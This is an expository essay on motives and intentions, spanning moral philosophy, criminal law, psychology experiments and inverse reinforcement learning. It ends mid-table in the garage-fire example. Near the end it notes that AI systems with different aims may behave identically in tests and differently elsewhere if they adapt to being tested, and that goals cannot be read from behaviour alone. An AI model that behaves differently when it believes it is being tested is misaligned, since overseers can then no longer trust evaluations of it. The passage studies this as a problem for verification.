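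Ross relied on the principle that people can have a duty to do something only if they can do it. He took a motive to be a belief and a desire, much like Davidson's primary reason. A woman who visits her sick uncle out of love thinks the visit will do him good, and wants that. She can cultivate such thoughts and desires over time, but can't produce them immediately. So it can't be her duty today to visit him out of love. Even if she already loves him, the reason she ought to visit is that it will help him, not that she would be acting from love.

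Crisp, in *The Right and the Morally Good*, thinks Ross's argument leaves a gap. Ross's opponent can accept that nobody has a duty to act from a motive she lacks, and still hold that someone who has a good motive ought to act from it. Crisp also doubts the principle that "ought" implies "can", at least if what we ought to do is what we have most reason to do. A man facing a charging tiger has a reason to jump six feet into the air and stay there until it leaves, although he can't.

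Ross had another argument, which applies only to the sense of duty:

1. Suppose it is a man's duty to keep a promise from a sense of duty.
2. To act from a sense of duty, he must think that it is his duty to keep the promise.
3. But by the supposition, his duty is not simply to keep it, but to keep it from a sense of duty, so his thought is false.
4. If we correct the thought by adding "from a sense of duty", the same problem arises for the corrected thought, and so on without end.

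Crisp replies that the man's thought is incomplete but not false. It is his duty to keep the promise, even if his duty involves more than that. Similarly, a philosopher might hold that we ought to help people out of concern for them, without wanting us to think about that duty as we help. Crisp's objection seems right, and it prevents Ross's regress from starting.

Ross is more convincing about how people decide what to do. People deciding what they ought to do usually think about what they have promised and whom they might help or hurt. In Ross's test case, a man can give many people a lot of pleasure while causing a little pain to someone he dislikes. He knows he would do this partly from kindness and partly from malice. He could instead give much less pleasure and cause no pain, purely from kindness. Ross thought the man would compare the pleasure and the pain, and wouldn't ask whether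 the purer motive made up for the smaller benefit.

People sometimes examine their motives before acting. According to one story, Plato was angry with a slave and told him that he would otherwise have punished him. Ross thought Plato would have been careless to let the slave off only because punishing him would satisfy Plato's anger, since Plato should also have considered what the slave deserved and how the punishment would affect the slave and others. Ross supposed instead that Plato held back because he knew his anger made him a bad judge of these things.

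### Choosing an act for the sake of an end

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who doesn't overcharge inexperienced customers, because honest prices are good for business. Another shopkeeper might want to overcharge them but refrain only because it is wrong. Kant thought only the second shopkeeper's action had moral worth, since a morally good action must be done for the sake of the moral law as well as conform to it.

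Ross could agree that both shopkeepers charge the right price and that only the conscientious one performs a morally good action. Ross also held that someone who did the right thing from self-interest all his life would not have done his whole duty, because he would have neglected the duty to cultivate a sense of duty.

In *Acting for a Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) disagrees with Ross about what people choose. She finds in both Kant and Aristotle the view that we choose and morally evaluate actions, each consisting of an act done for the sake of an end. *Korsgaard on Self-Constitution* (2017) discusses the formula for this structure, "to-do-this-act-for-the-sake-of-this-end". On this view, two shopkeepers who charge the same fair price perform the same act but choose different actions if one does it to keep his customers and the other does it to deal fairly with them.

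Ross thought that someone who decides to do her duty chooses only the act. She already has a sense of duty when she chooses, and she takes for granted that it will last until she has acted. Korsgaard holds that a person who acts for a reason also endorses her motivation as appropriate, so her choice includes the end as well as the act.

Distinguishing ends from feelings makes this disagreement easier to settle. People can't decide to feel love for a sick uncle, but they do decide which ends to pursue. A woman who decides to go to the bank has normally decided to go there for a purpose, such as repaying a loan. The debtor who hopes to ruin his creditor could give up that aim and still dislike him as much as before. Ross's argument from what people can do therefore works against duties to have feelings, but not against duties to avoid certain ends.

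It is still unclear what a duty to avoid an end would require of the debtor. He will pay the same money on the same day whether or not he gives up his aim. If he asks a friend what he ought to do, the friend can simply tell him to pay.

### The pilot and the informer

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon argued that an agent's intentions seldom bear directly on whether an act is permissible. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory, knowing that this will kill children nearby. He needs to know how important the factory is and how many people will die. As Judith Jarvis Thomson had pointed out, it would be strange to tell him to examine whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. Anscombe, by contrast, thought that a bombing could be murder because the deaths were the chosen means.

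Scanlon argued that intentions often seem to matter because they help us predict what someone will do next, and because they affect what his action means to other people and how much they can blame him. A pilot who wants to kill the children may come back if they survive, while one who wants to destroy the factory will go home once he has done so. Scanlon also allowed some exceptions, such as when someone pretends to care about another person.

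This deals with the case of Mill's tyrant, who saves his enemy from drowning in order to torture him. The tyrant ought to pull his enemy out of the water and not torture him. A bystander who knows the plan might have good reason to keep the two men apart, because of the torture that would follow. We can say all this without deciding whether the rescue and the torture are one act.

Scanlon's view is less convincing when applied to the pilot. Suppose he bombs the factory only because he wants the children dead, and would have bombed a field if they had been playing there instead. According to Scanlon, the attack is permissible if the factory is important enough to justify it. Many people would say that the pilot murders the children, even though another pilot could lawfully drop the same bombs. Scanlon can strongly condemn the pilot's reasons, but he has to deny that they make the bombing impermissible.

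In *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, Sverdlik asks whether motives can make the difference between right and wrong. In his example, Jane and Anita each tell the police where a fugitive named Smith is hiding, Jane out of revenge and Anita out of public spirit. Some people believe Jane might act wrongly and Anita rightly. Sverdlik argues that motives do sometimes affect whether an action is right, and that consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, can explain why. He still finds it understandable that consequentialists from Jeremy Bentham to G. E. Moore were sceptical that motives matter in this way.

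Acting from revenge could have bad results of its own, such as prolonging a feud or making Jane more willing to hurt the next person who offends her. But if Smith is dangerous, his arrest probably matters more than these results, and it would be odd to tell Jane to keep quiet until she stops hating him. Scanlon could also say that if her action is wrong because it prolongs the feud, then the feud makes it wrong, not her motive.

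A motive seems more likely to affect whether an action is right when the agent is free to act either way. A landlord with two equally good applicants may turn down either, perhaps by tossing a coin. But if he turns one down because of her race, he seems to wrong her. He can avoid this by leaving her race out of his decision, without having to produce a good motive at a moment's notice, so Ross's argument about control doesn't excuse him.

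### Motive and intention in criminal law

Lawyers generally hold that a defendant's motive doesn't affect whether she is guilty of a crime, though it may affect her sentence. Güver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, calls this the Irrelevance Thesis and illustrates it with the English case of *Inglis*. A man fell out of an ambulance and suffered severe head injuries that left him in a coma. The early prognosis was positive, but his mother was so distraught that she killed him with an injection of heroin to end what she saw as his suffering. The court held her liable for murder despite her compassionate motive, because she had intended to kill him.

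Her motive could still matter to the sentence. A murderer in England and Wales must receive a life sentence, but under the Sentencing Act 2020 a judge may set a shorter minimum term if the offender believed the killing was an act of mercy.

The Irrelevance Thesis is difficult to assess because lawyers disagree about what a motive is. According to what Güver calls the Separation Thesis, motives are distinct from intentions and cause them, and they include emotions and character traits, such as the mother's compassion. According to the Connection Thesis, a motive is a further intention, beyond the one that the crime requires. The mother intended to kill her son, and her motive was the further intention to end his suffering.

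Burglary is awkward for anyone who accepts both the Connection Thesis and the Irrelevance Thesis. In English law, a trespasser who enters a building intending to steal is guilty of burglary even if he takes nothing. His further intention is part of the offence, so if the Connection Thesis is true, a motive is part of it too. Lawyers can avoid this result by using "motive" only for aims that are not part of any offence's definition, but then it is trivially true that motives are irrelevant to guilt.

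Güver wants a single account that covers both the mother's compassion and the burglar's aim. He proposes that a motive is a "focal desire", the furthest desire that is guiding the agent and whose satisfaction would complete what she is doing. A woman queuing for ice cream may also want to be happy, but that desire does little to direct her behaviour, so her motive is to eat ice cream. If she can't find her wallet and starts to panic, her motive for searching her bag becomes to find the wallet. On this account, the mother's motive was a desire to end her son's suffering, and the burglar's was a desire to steal.

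Güver concludes that if intention is relevant to criminal liability, motive must be relevant too. Lawyers often say that an intention identifies what someone did, while a motive explains why. He replies that a motive can also identify what someone did, as when a man says he avenged his brother, and that a further intention can explain why. This is a good objection to the claim that motives are irrelevant by nature. But it doesn't follow that a court should consider every motive, since the law doesn't consider every intention either. The mother intended to kill her son as a means of ending his suffering, and legislators may have good reasons to forbid killing, whatever end it serves.

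### Crimes of bias

Laws on bias crimes make motive an explicit factor in punishment. In 1989, Todd Mitchell, a young black man in Wisconsin, urged a group to attack a white boy walking past, and they beat him so badly that he was in a coma for four days. The battery normally carried a maximum sentence of two years, but state law raised it to seven because the jury found that Mitchell had selected the boy for his race. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It noted that judges had traditionally considered motives in sentencing, and accepted that a state could regard bias crimes as more harmful because they are more likely to provoke retaliation and unrest.

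This defence resembles the consequentialist explanation of why Jane's revenge might matter, and it has a similar weakness. People who wrongly believe that an attack was racist may be just as frightened and angry as if it had been. If the harm were the only justification for the law, the motive people believed the attacker had should matter as much as his real one. The Wisconsin jury, however, had to decide why Mitchell actually chose his victim. A supporter of the law might do better to say that choosing a victim by race is worse in itself, but would then have to give up the idea that a motive affects only our opinion of the agent.

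Bias can be part of an offence. Section 249 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a federal crime to wilfully injure someone because of actual or perceived race, colour, religion or national origin. Someone who inflicts the same injury over a parking space may be guilty of assault under state law, but not of this crime.

It isn't clear whether "because of race" describes a motive or an intention. Hatred of a group is a feeling that might cause someone to form an intention, as the Separation Thesis requires of a motive. But an attacker can choose victims by race without hating them, just as a robber may choose old people because he expects them not to fight back. The Wisconsin law required only that the offender select his victim because of race, so it could apply to an attacker who felt no hatred.

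The US Supreme Court considered the difference between an action and its motive in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000). Charles Apprendi had fired several shots into the home of a black family. According to the police, he said he didn't want them in the neighbourhood because they were black, but he later retracted this. The judge found it more likely than not that he had acted from bias and sentenced him to twelve years, two more than the usual maximum. New Jersey argued that this finding concerned only his motive and so was a matter for sentencing. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury had to make the finding beyond reasonable doubt. In the majority's view, a defendant's purpose in committing a crime is about as close as anything can be to an element of the offence.

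## Experiments on people's motives and their reports of them

The woman who poisons Charles may be wrong about her own motive, but Davidson gave no evidence about how often such mistakes happen. If they are common, a court can't establish even an honest defendant's motive by asking him. Psychologists have studied these mistakes by partly controlling the causes of people's choices and then asking them why they chose as they did.

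### Stockings and detergent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody who explained a choice mentioned position. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had mattered. In a similar study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the right-hand end. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

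In another study, 81 male students memorized pairs of words. Learning "ocean" with "moon" made a student more likely to say "Tide" when the researchers later asked him to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the cue raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

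Some of these explanations may have been true. If the averages held for Tide, about half of the students who said "Tide" after learning the cue would have said it anyway. A student whose mother used Tide may have thought of it for that reason.

The reports of students who watched an interview with a college teacher are harder to defend. Half the students saw him act pleasant and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him act cold and rigid. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most of the first group found them attractive and most of the second group found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made these traits seem worse.

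Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. They argued that someone who explains her choice is judging what would plausibly cause a person to choose that way, so she will be right only if the actual cause was noticeable and plausible. They supported this with a study in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect, so the readers seemed to have no inside knowledge.

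Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They added that they had chosen badly, since most of the influences they expected to find had no effect. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review of earlier research was selective, and that their own data do not hold up once we allow for participants' guesses about what an experimenter wants to hear. It also objects to treating agreement between participants and observers as evidence that participants lack inside knowledge. This seems right, because if a cause is obvious, observers can guess it and give the same answer as participants who know it from the inside. Other critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A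 reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's later experiment found evidence that people did have access to these processes.

Even if we accept the results, it isn't clear that the people choosing stockings were wrong about their reasons. The position of the stockings was a cause of their choices, but nobody treated it as a reason to choose a pair. A woman who pointed to the pair on the right did so to tell the interviewer which was best, and nothing in the study suggests that she was wrong about that purpose. Her mistake was about why that pair seemed best to her. Someone can have what Anscombe called practical knowledge of her action without knowing everything that influenced her.

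Like Davidson's example of the climber, the study also shows that something can cause a choice without being a reason for it. So varying one factor and measuring its effect is not enough to meet Davidson's challenge. We would also need to know whether the factor worked by giving people a reason.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could show that position affected people's choices overall but not that it affected any particular person's choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers had cited but no research programme had carried on.

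Experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked. The others noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Even when the researchers counted every sign of suspicion, including those from later interviews, the figure was no higher than 26 per cent.

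People missed the swaps about equally often whether independent raters had judged the paired faces fairly similar or dissimilar. Participants who could look for as long as they liked noticed somewhat more swaps than those who had two or five seconds. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted such a swap.

People defended the wrong face much as they defended their real choices. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between those explanations and the rest. Some participants mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman and was then handed a photograph of a dark-haired one might say he chose her for her dark hair, which can't have been his reason. But he may still have had a reason for pointing at the blonde woman, such as her smile.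 Some explanations even gave the original reason, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said she had chosen the woman for her smile.

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which people usually invent their reasons, even for choices they did make. The similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish this, because an invented explanation can resemble an accurate one. The participants also had a photograph in their hands and no cause to suspect the experimenter, so they were misled by evidence that is normally reliable. The researchers had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them.

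Choice blindness seems robust. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that researchers have replicated it with consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms. It is less clear whether people who don't report a swap have failed to notice it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they detect swaps covertly. If so, people may keep better track of their choices than their explanations suggest.

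People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. People seem to judge whether an outcome is the one they chose partly by the movement that led to it, not only by whether they like it.

These results are a problem for the view that a sincere answer to "Why?" settles what someone's reason was. The man with the photograph answers sincerely but is wrong. Anscombe could reply that she was mainly interested in what people know about an action while they are doing it, whereas he is explaining a choice he has already made, with a misleading photograph in front of him. That would defend practical knowledge, but it doesn't help a court, which nearly always has to ask about past actions.

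### Generosity from empathy and from gratitude

In 2016, researchers at the University of Zurich published a study that tried to identify people's motives without asking about them. They first tried to give two groups different motives for being generous. In one group, each participant repeatedly watched a partner receive painful electric shocks, which tends to arouse empathy. In the other, a partner gave up money to spare the participant some shocks, so that the participant would want to return the kindness. Everyone also had a second partner, toward whom the researchers tried not to create any special motive. All the partners worked for the researchers, and participants in both groups received the same number of shocks.

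The participants then lay in a brain scanner and repeatedly chose between taking the larger amount of money for themselves and giving some of it up so that a partner would get more. They were more generous to the partner they had seen suffer, or who had helped them, than to the other partner. This difference was about the same in both groups, so the researchers had two sets of similar choices that presumably came from different motives.

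The brain scans also looked alike at first, and the researchers could not find a single region that was more active when people gave out of empathy than when they gave to return a kindness. They then estimated connectivity, or how strongly activity in one region seems to influence activity in another, for three regions. They trained a computer program to sort people into the two groups using the seven resulting estimates. The program classified each participant using only what it had learned from the others, and it was right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With only the three most useful estimates, it was right 77 per cent of the time, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers chose those estimates using the same 34 people.

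The researchers concluded that different motives are distinct in the brain. But the program detected which experience people had been through, and watching someone suffer differs from receiving help in more than the motive it produces. For example, people who had received help liked their partner more, and one of the connections the program relied on was stronger the more they liked him. The scans may therefore partly have shown affection for the partner rather than the wish to repay him. *Neural Mechanisms of Reciprocity Availability and Expectancy Violation During Social Interaction* studied how people's brains respond to signs that others will or won't reciprocate. It found partly different patterns across many regions but did not identify a mechanism specific to reciprocity, and it calls for larger samples.

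If the scans did distinguish empathy from a wish to repay, they would support the everyday view that two people can do the same thing from different motives, at least if giving up the same money counts as doing the same thing. The scans can't settle whether it does. Joseph would count the two groups' choices as different acts, as he did with the three men eating oysters, while Ross would count them as the same act.

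These results also don't show that the motive is a separate event that causes the choice, because the researchers measured connectivity while people were making their generous choices. A causalist can say the difference in connectivity belongs to what produced the choices, but a follower of Anscombe can say it belongs to the choosing itself, as the order of the notes belongs to a tune.

The experiment is more informative about whether an observer can infer a motive from behaviour. The change in how often people were generous did not reveal which group they were in. When the researchers also used how generous each person had been to the other partner, they sorted people correctly 64 per cent of the time, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. One reason may be that the two motives affected different people. Empathy made the more selfish participants more generous, while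 a partner's kindness had this effect only on those who were already fairly generous. Each subgroup had at most nine people, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

### When people decide to move

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published an experiment that seemed to challenge the idea that intentions cause actions, because the brain appeared to start producing a movement before the person intended to make it. They asked people to move a hand whenever they chose and to report when they had decided to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes such movements. It began several hundred milliseconds before the reported time of the decision. Libet took the build-up to be an unconscious decision, which would mean that the conscious decision came too late to start the movement.

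Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2012. Brain activity always drifts up and down at random, and a person with no reason to move at one moment rather than another may move whenever this drift crosses a threshold. If a boat drifts around a harbour and sometimes bumps into the quay, averaging films of the last minute before each bump will make the boat seem to head steadily for the quay, although nobody was steering it. Researchers calculate the readiness potential similarly, by averaging the activity that came before movements and ignoring times when the activity rose and no movement followed. Schurger continues to develop this model in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018).

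On this view, the decision comes after the build-up has started. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, the model's proponents place the decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of it. Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential reflects. *Probing for intentions* concludes that its early part doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) studied actions that people performed through a device connected to the brain. They found that responses in the motor cortex coincided with the moment people felt their intention begin.

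*The performance of mind* raises a simpler objection to Libet's conclusion. His participants had already consciously decided to move their hands when they agreed to do what he asked, before the build-up began. At most, their awareness of exactly when they were going to move came late. If someone had asked a participant why she moved her hand, she could have said that the experiment required it. If asked why she moved it at that moment, she would probably have said "For no particular reason." Her motive for moving was there all along, but it didn't determine when she would move.

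In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the readiness potential also comes before choices that people make for a reason. They showed participants the names of two charities at a time. In some trials, participants pressed a key for the charity they wanted to receive $1,000. In others, they used the same keys, but each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

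The 18 people in the analysis took about 2.3 seconds over the choices that mattered and 1 second over the arbitrary ones. Their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time when the choice mattered and 52 per cent when it was arbitrary. The readiness potential appeared clearly before the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found no reliable sign of it before the choices that mattered. A different signal, which reflects the preparation of one hand or the other, looked the same in both conditions. The readiness potential therefore can't be a general sign that someone is about to move.

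Establishing that a brain signal is absent is difficult, especially with 18 people. One statistical test was inconclusive, and Maoz and colleagues accept that the signal may be much weaker rather than absent before choices that matter. They also did not measure when people became conscious of deciding, and they say their results do not show that consciousness plays a larger part in such choices. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to extend Libet's conclusion from arbitrary movements to a decision to poison a household or repay a debt.

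The arbitrary trials resemble the case of the woman who can't choose between Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie. A participant had a reason to press one of the keys, since that was her task, but no reason to press the left one instead of the right. According to Maoz and colleagues, random activity in the brain can settle such choices, while the value that people place on the charities settles the choices that matter. This fits the causalist view that people's preferences help to cause the choices they have reasons for. But it doesn't refute the view that reasons explain actions in another way, because the experiment measured the correlation between preferences and choices, which both sides expect.

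### Wanting to move without moving

In 2009, Michel Desmurget and his colleagues reported that electrical stimulation of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, could make patients feel an urge to move. A later review, *Neuropsychology of the parietal lobe*, cites such results as evidence that people can be conscious of an intention to move whether or not they carry out the movement.

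The evidence comes from very few people. According to *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, one of four patients had a brain tumour near where the surgeons stimulated, which may have changed how that part of the brain was organized. In that paper's own experiment, magnetic pulses over a parietal region produced no sensation of movement, while pulses over two regions more directly involved in controlling movement did. The two studies differed in the site and length of stimulation, and also in what they measured, since wanting to move an arm is different from feeling that it is moving. The illusory sensations resemble what Wittgenstein imagined for his laboratory subject, whose arm lies still.

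Surgeons can produce an urge to move with an electrode, which shows that one kind of desire can occur without any action, and everyone in the dispute can accept this. The urge also seems to lack a purpose, since a patient who suddenly wants to move her hand may not see any point in moving it. If she gave in, her action would be more like scratching an itch than like pumping water to fill a cistern. Followers of Anscombe can say that the electrode produced a sensation, not an intention.

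A magnetic stimulation experiment gives better evidence that an intention can affect a movement. Zschorlich and Köhling (2013), in *How Thoughts Give Rise to Action*, asked people to form a strong intention to make a particular movement, then stimulated the motor cortex just enough to make the forearm muscles respond. The intention determined the direction and force of the resulting movement. Without an intention, the pulse caused only weak muscle activity with no particular direction.

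A causalist can point out that the person's intention came before the pulse and influenced the movement in the right way, since the arm's direction depended on what she intended. Yet the experimenters' pulse set off the movement, so it seems wrong to say that she simply moved her arm. Like the climber's thought of letting go, her intention helped to produce a matching movement without clearly making it her action.

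## Inferring an agent's goals and intentions from its behaviour

In the Zurich experiment, participants gave up money from two different motives, and their motive could not be identified from how often they gave. The researchers could turn to brain scans, but most people who want to know someone's aims can observe only behaviour. Economists and computer scientists have studied how much can in principle be inferred from behaviour, using mathematical models of an agent that may represent a person, an animal or a computer program.

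### Goals, beliefs and a way of choosing

A standard model of an agent has three separate parts. A utility function scores how good each outcome is for the agent. The agent's beliefs give the probability of each outcome under each option. A procedure then turns these into a policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. The procedure usually chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

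Suppose Larry assigns a utility of 6 to a haircut and −1 to the walk to the barber, Gus, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Gus is open. Going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, and staying at home has 0, so he goes. If he thinks the chance is only 10 per cent, going has an expected utility of −0.4 and he stays at home, although he wants the haircut just as much. In the model, the action can therefore change while the motive stays the same, but only because the model's designers made them separate parts. A follower of Anscombe could use the same arithmetic without agreeing that a desire inside Larry causes him to walk.

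In reinforcement learning, where programmers train a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does, the utility function is called a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, tries to infer the reward function behind an expert's behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell hoped to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave successfully. A reward function is often much shorter than a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. A goal such as "get to the shop quickly without hitting anyone" also applies to roads on which no expert has driven.

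### One policy, many goals

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the expert chooses the best option, or departs from it only by random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as planning badly or giving in to temptation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer about someone without knowing how rational that person is. They used the term "planner" for the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. They assumed that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, and so can predict what the person will do in every situation.

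Even an observer who knows a person's entire policy can't work out from it what the person wants. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy in question. A person who chooses to get haircuts could therefore hate them, if his choices don't depend on what he hates.

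Some of the rival pairs look less contrived. Suppose the man at the pump can either pump or rest, and let R be a reward function that gives 1 to pumping and 0 to resting. Its negative, −R, gives −1 to pumping and 0 to resting.

| | Value under R | Value under −R |
|---|---|---|
| He pumps | 1 | −1 |
| He rests | 0 | 0 |

Suppose R assigns 1 to pumping and 0 to not pumping. A man who maximises R will pump, and so will a man who minimises −R, because −1 is less than 0. The same holds for any number of options and situations, since reversing the signs reverses the ranking and choosing the lowest number reverses it again. No observation of a man's behaviour could therefore show whether he is very good at getting what he wants or very good at getting the opposite.

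The claim that these are one motive in two notations assumes that people mostly pursue what they want, which the behaviour of the man at the pump can't establish on its own. Given that assumption, if someone reliably brings about whatever has the lowest number, the numbers seem to measure what he dislikes, and I think most people would say this of the man at the pump.

The assumption matters in practice because a machine that inferred that the man's real reward function was −R, and that he was very bad at pursuing it, would try to help him by stopping him from pumping.

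Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case in which the agent is competent on either interpretation. Alice is playing poker and must call Bob's bet or fold. She has a full house, which only four tens could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching way of judging Bob's cards. An observer could learn more by letting Alice see Bob's cards and watching what she does, but only by assuming that she will then act sensibly on her wishes.

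### Whether simplicity helps

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. This measure doesn't help to choose between maximising R and minimising −R, because the program for the second is only about two minus signs longer.

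Simplicity also favours some absurd pairs. One gives the person no preferences and a planner that contains the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This second pair implies that people always do exactly what they want. Both pairs take hardly longer to describe than the policy, and no pair can be much shorter, because the policy can be computed from the pair.

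A description that people would find reasonable is probably longer. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the description would have to take a side. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a "reasonable" language, which has no agreed definition.

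Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Since people often agree about one another's motives, they presumably share many of these assumptions. Davidson made a similar assumption, but he considered coherence part of having beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann instead allow that a person with a given reward function might have almost no rationality.

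Their result limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, but there may still be a fact about what Alice wants. They suggest that we might find it by looking at how she decides. One version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. A programmer could see this difference in a program with accurately named variables. Brains have no such labels, so an observer would first have to work out which state of Alice's brain represented her chance of winning.

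### Recovering goals with stronger assumptions

Even when an agent chooses perfectly, its behaviour leaves some uncertainty about its goals. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, if we assume the agent gets a bonus for entering a room and an equal penalty for leaving it, the two cancel out and its behaviour doesn't change. Observing the agent in more environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to results, an inferred reward function will work in a new environment despite some remaining uncertainty about it.

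An observer who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal, if the agent always maximises utility and generalises perfectly to new environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

An agent's beliefs can also be hard to infer from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, suppose that an observer knows an agent's goal and that the agent pursues it as well as its beliefs allow. In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. It has learned that treatment A gives a good result in 60 per cent of patients and treatment B in 40 per cent. Then it meets patients who take a second drug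 that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the earlier results equally well. On one, A will work for 80 per cent of these patients and B for 20 per cent. On the other, A will work for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. An observer can't tell which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes results showing that we can work out an agent's model of the world from its policy if we know its goals and it copes well with a large enough range of changes or tasks. For tasks that consist of n steps in sequence, the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails. These results are compatible with the medical example, because there the observer has seen the system in only one environment. If we don't know the goal, we can't recover both the goal and the model from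 behaviour without further assumptions, because an unusual goal can cancel the effect of an unusual belief, as it does in Alice's poker game.

An observer may also be unable to create the situations in which two goals would lead to different behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that AI systems with different aims may behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, especially if they adapt to being tested. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal which aim a system has.

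Some researchers therefore look inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* searches for internal representations that bear on a goal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies an agent in a simple grid world, where the researchers know the best move from every square. It distinguishes between mistakes about where things are, unsuitable preferences, and failures to act on relevant information that the system has. Decoding information from a network shows only that the information is available, not that it affects what the system does. Davidson's problem about reasons is similar, since Larry wanted cream soda when he set off for his haircut, but that wasn't why he went.

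### The garage fire

An observer may want to know which results an agent was aiming at with a particular action, rather than everything the agent values. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts, in a way meant for machines as well as people. In the simplest form of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another option would make that option at least as good for the agent as the action it chose. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

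In the main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose that Bob values the insurance at 10, the fire at −2, and the loss of the car at 0 because he doesn't care about it. Burning the garage is then worth 10 − 2 + 0 = 8 to him. We compare this with what he would get by not burning it if various outcomes were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcome | Bob's utility if he doesn't burn the garage |
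|---|---|
| None | 0 |
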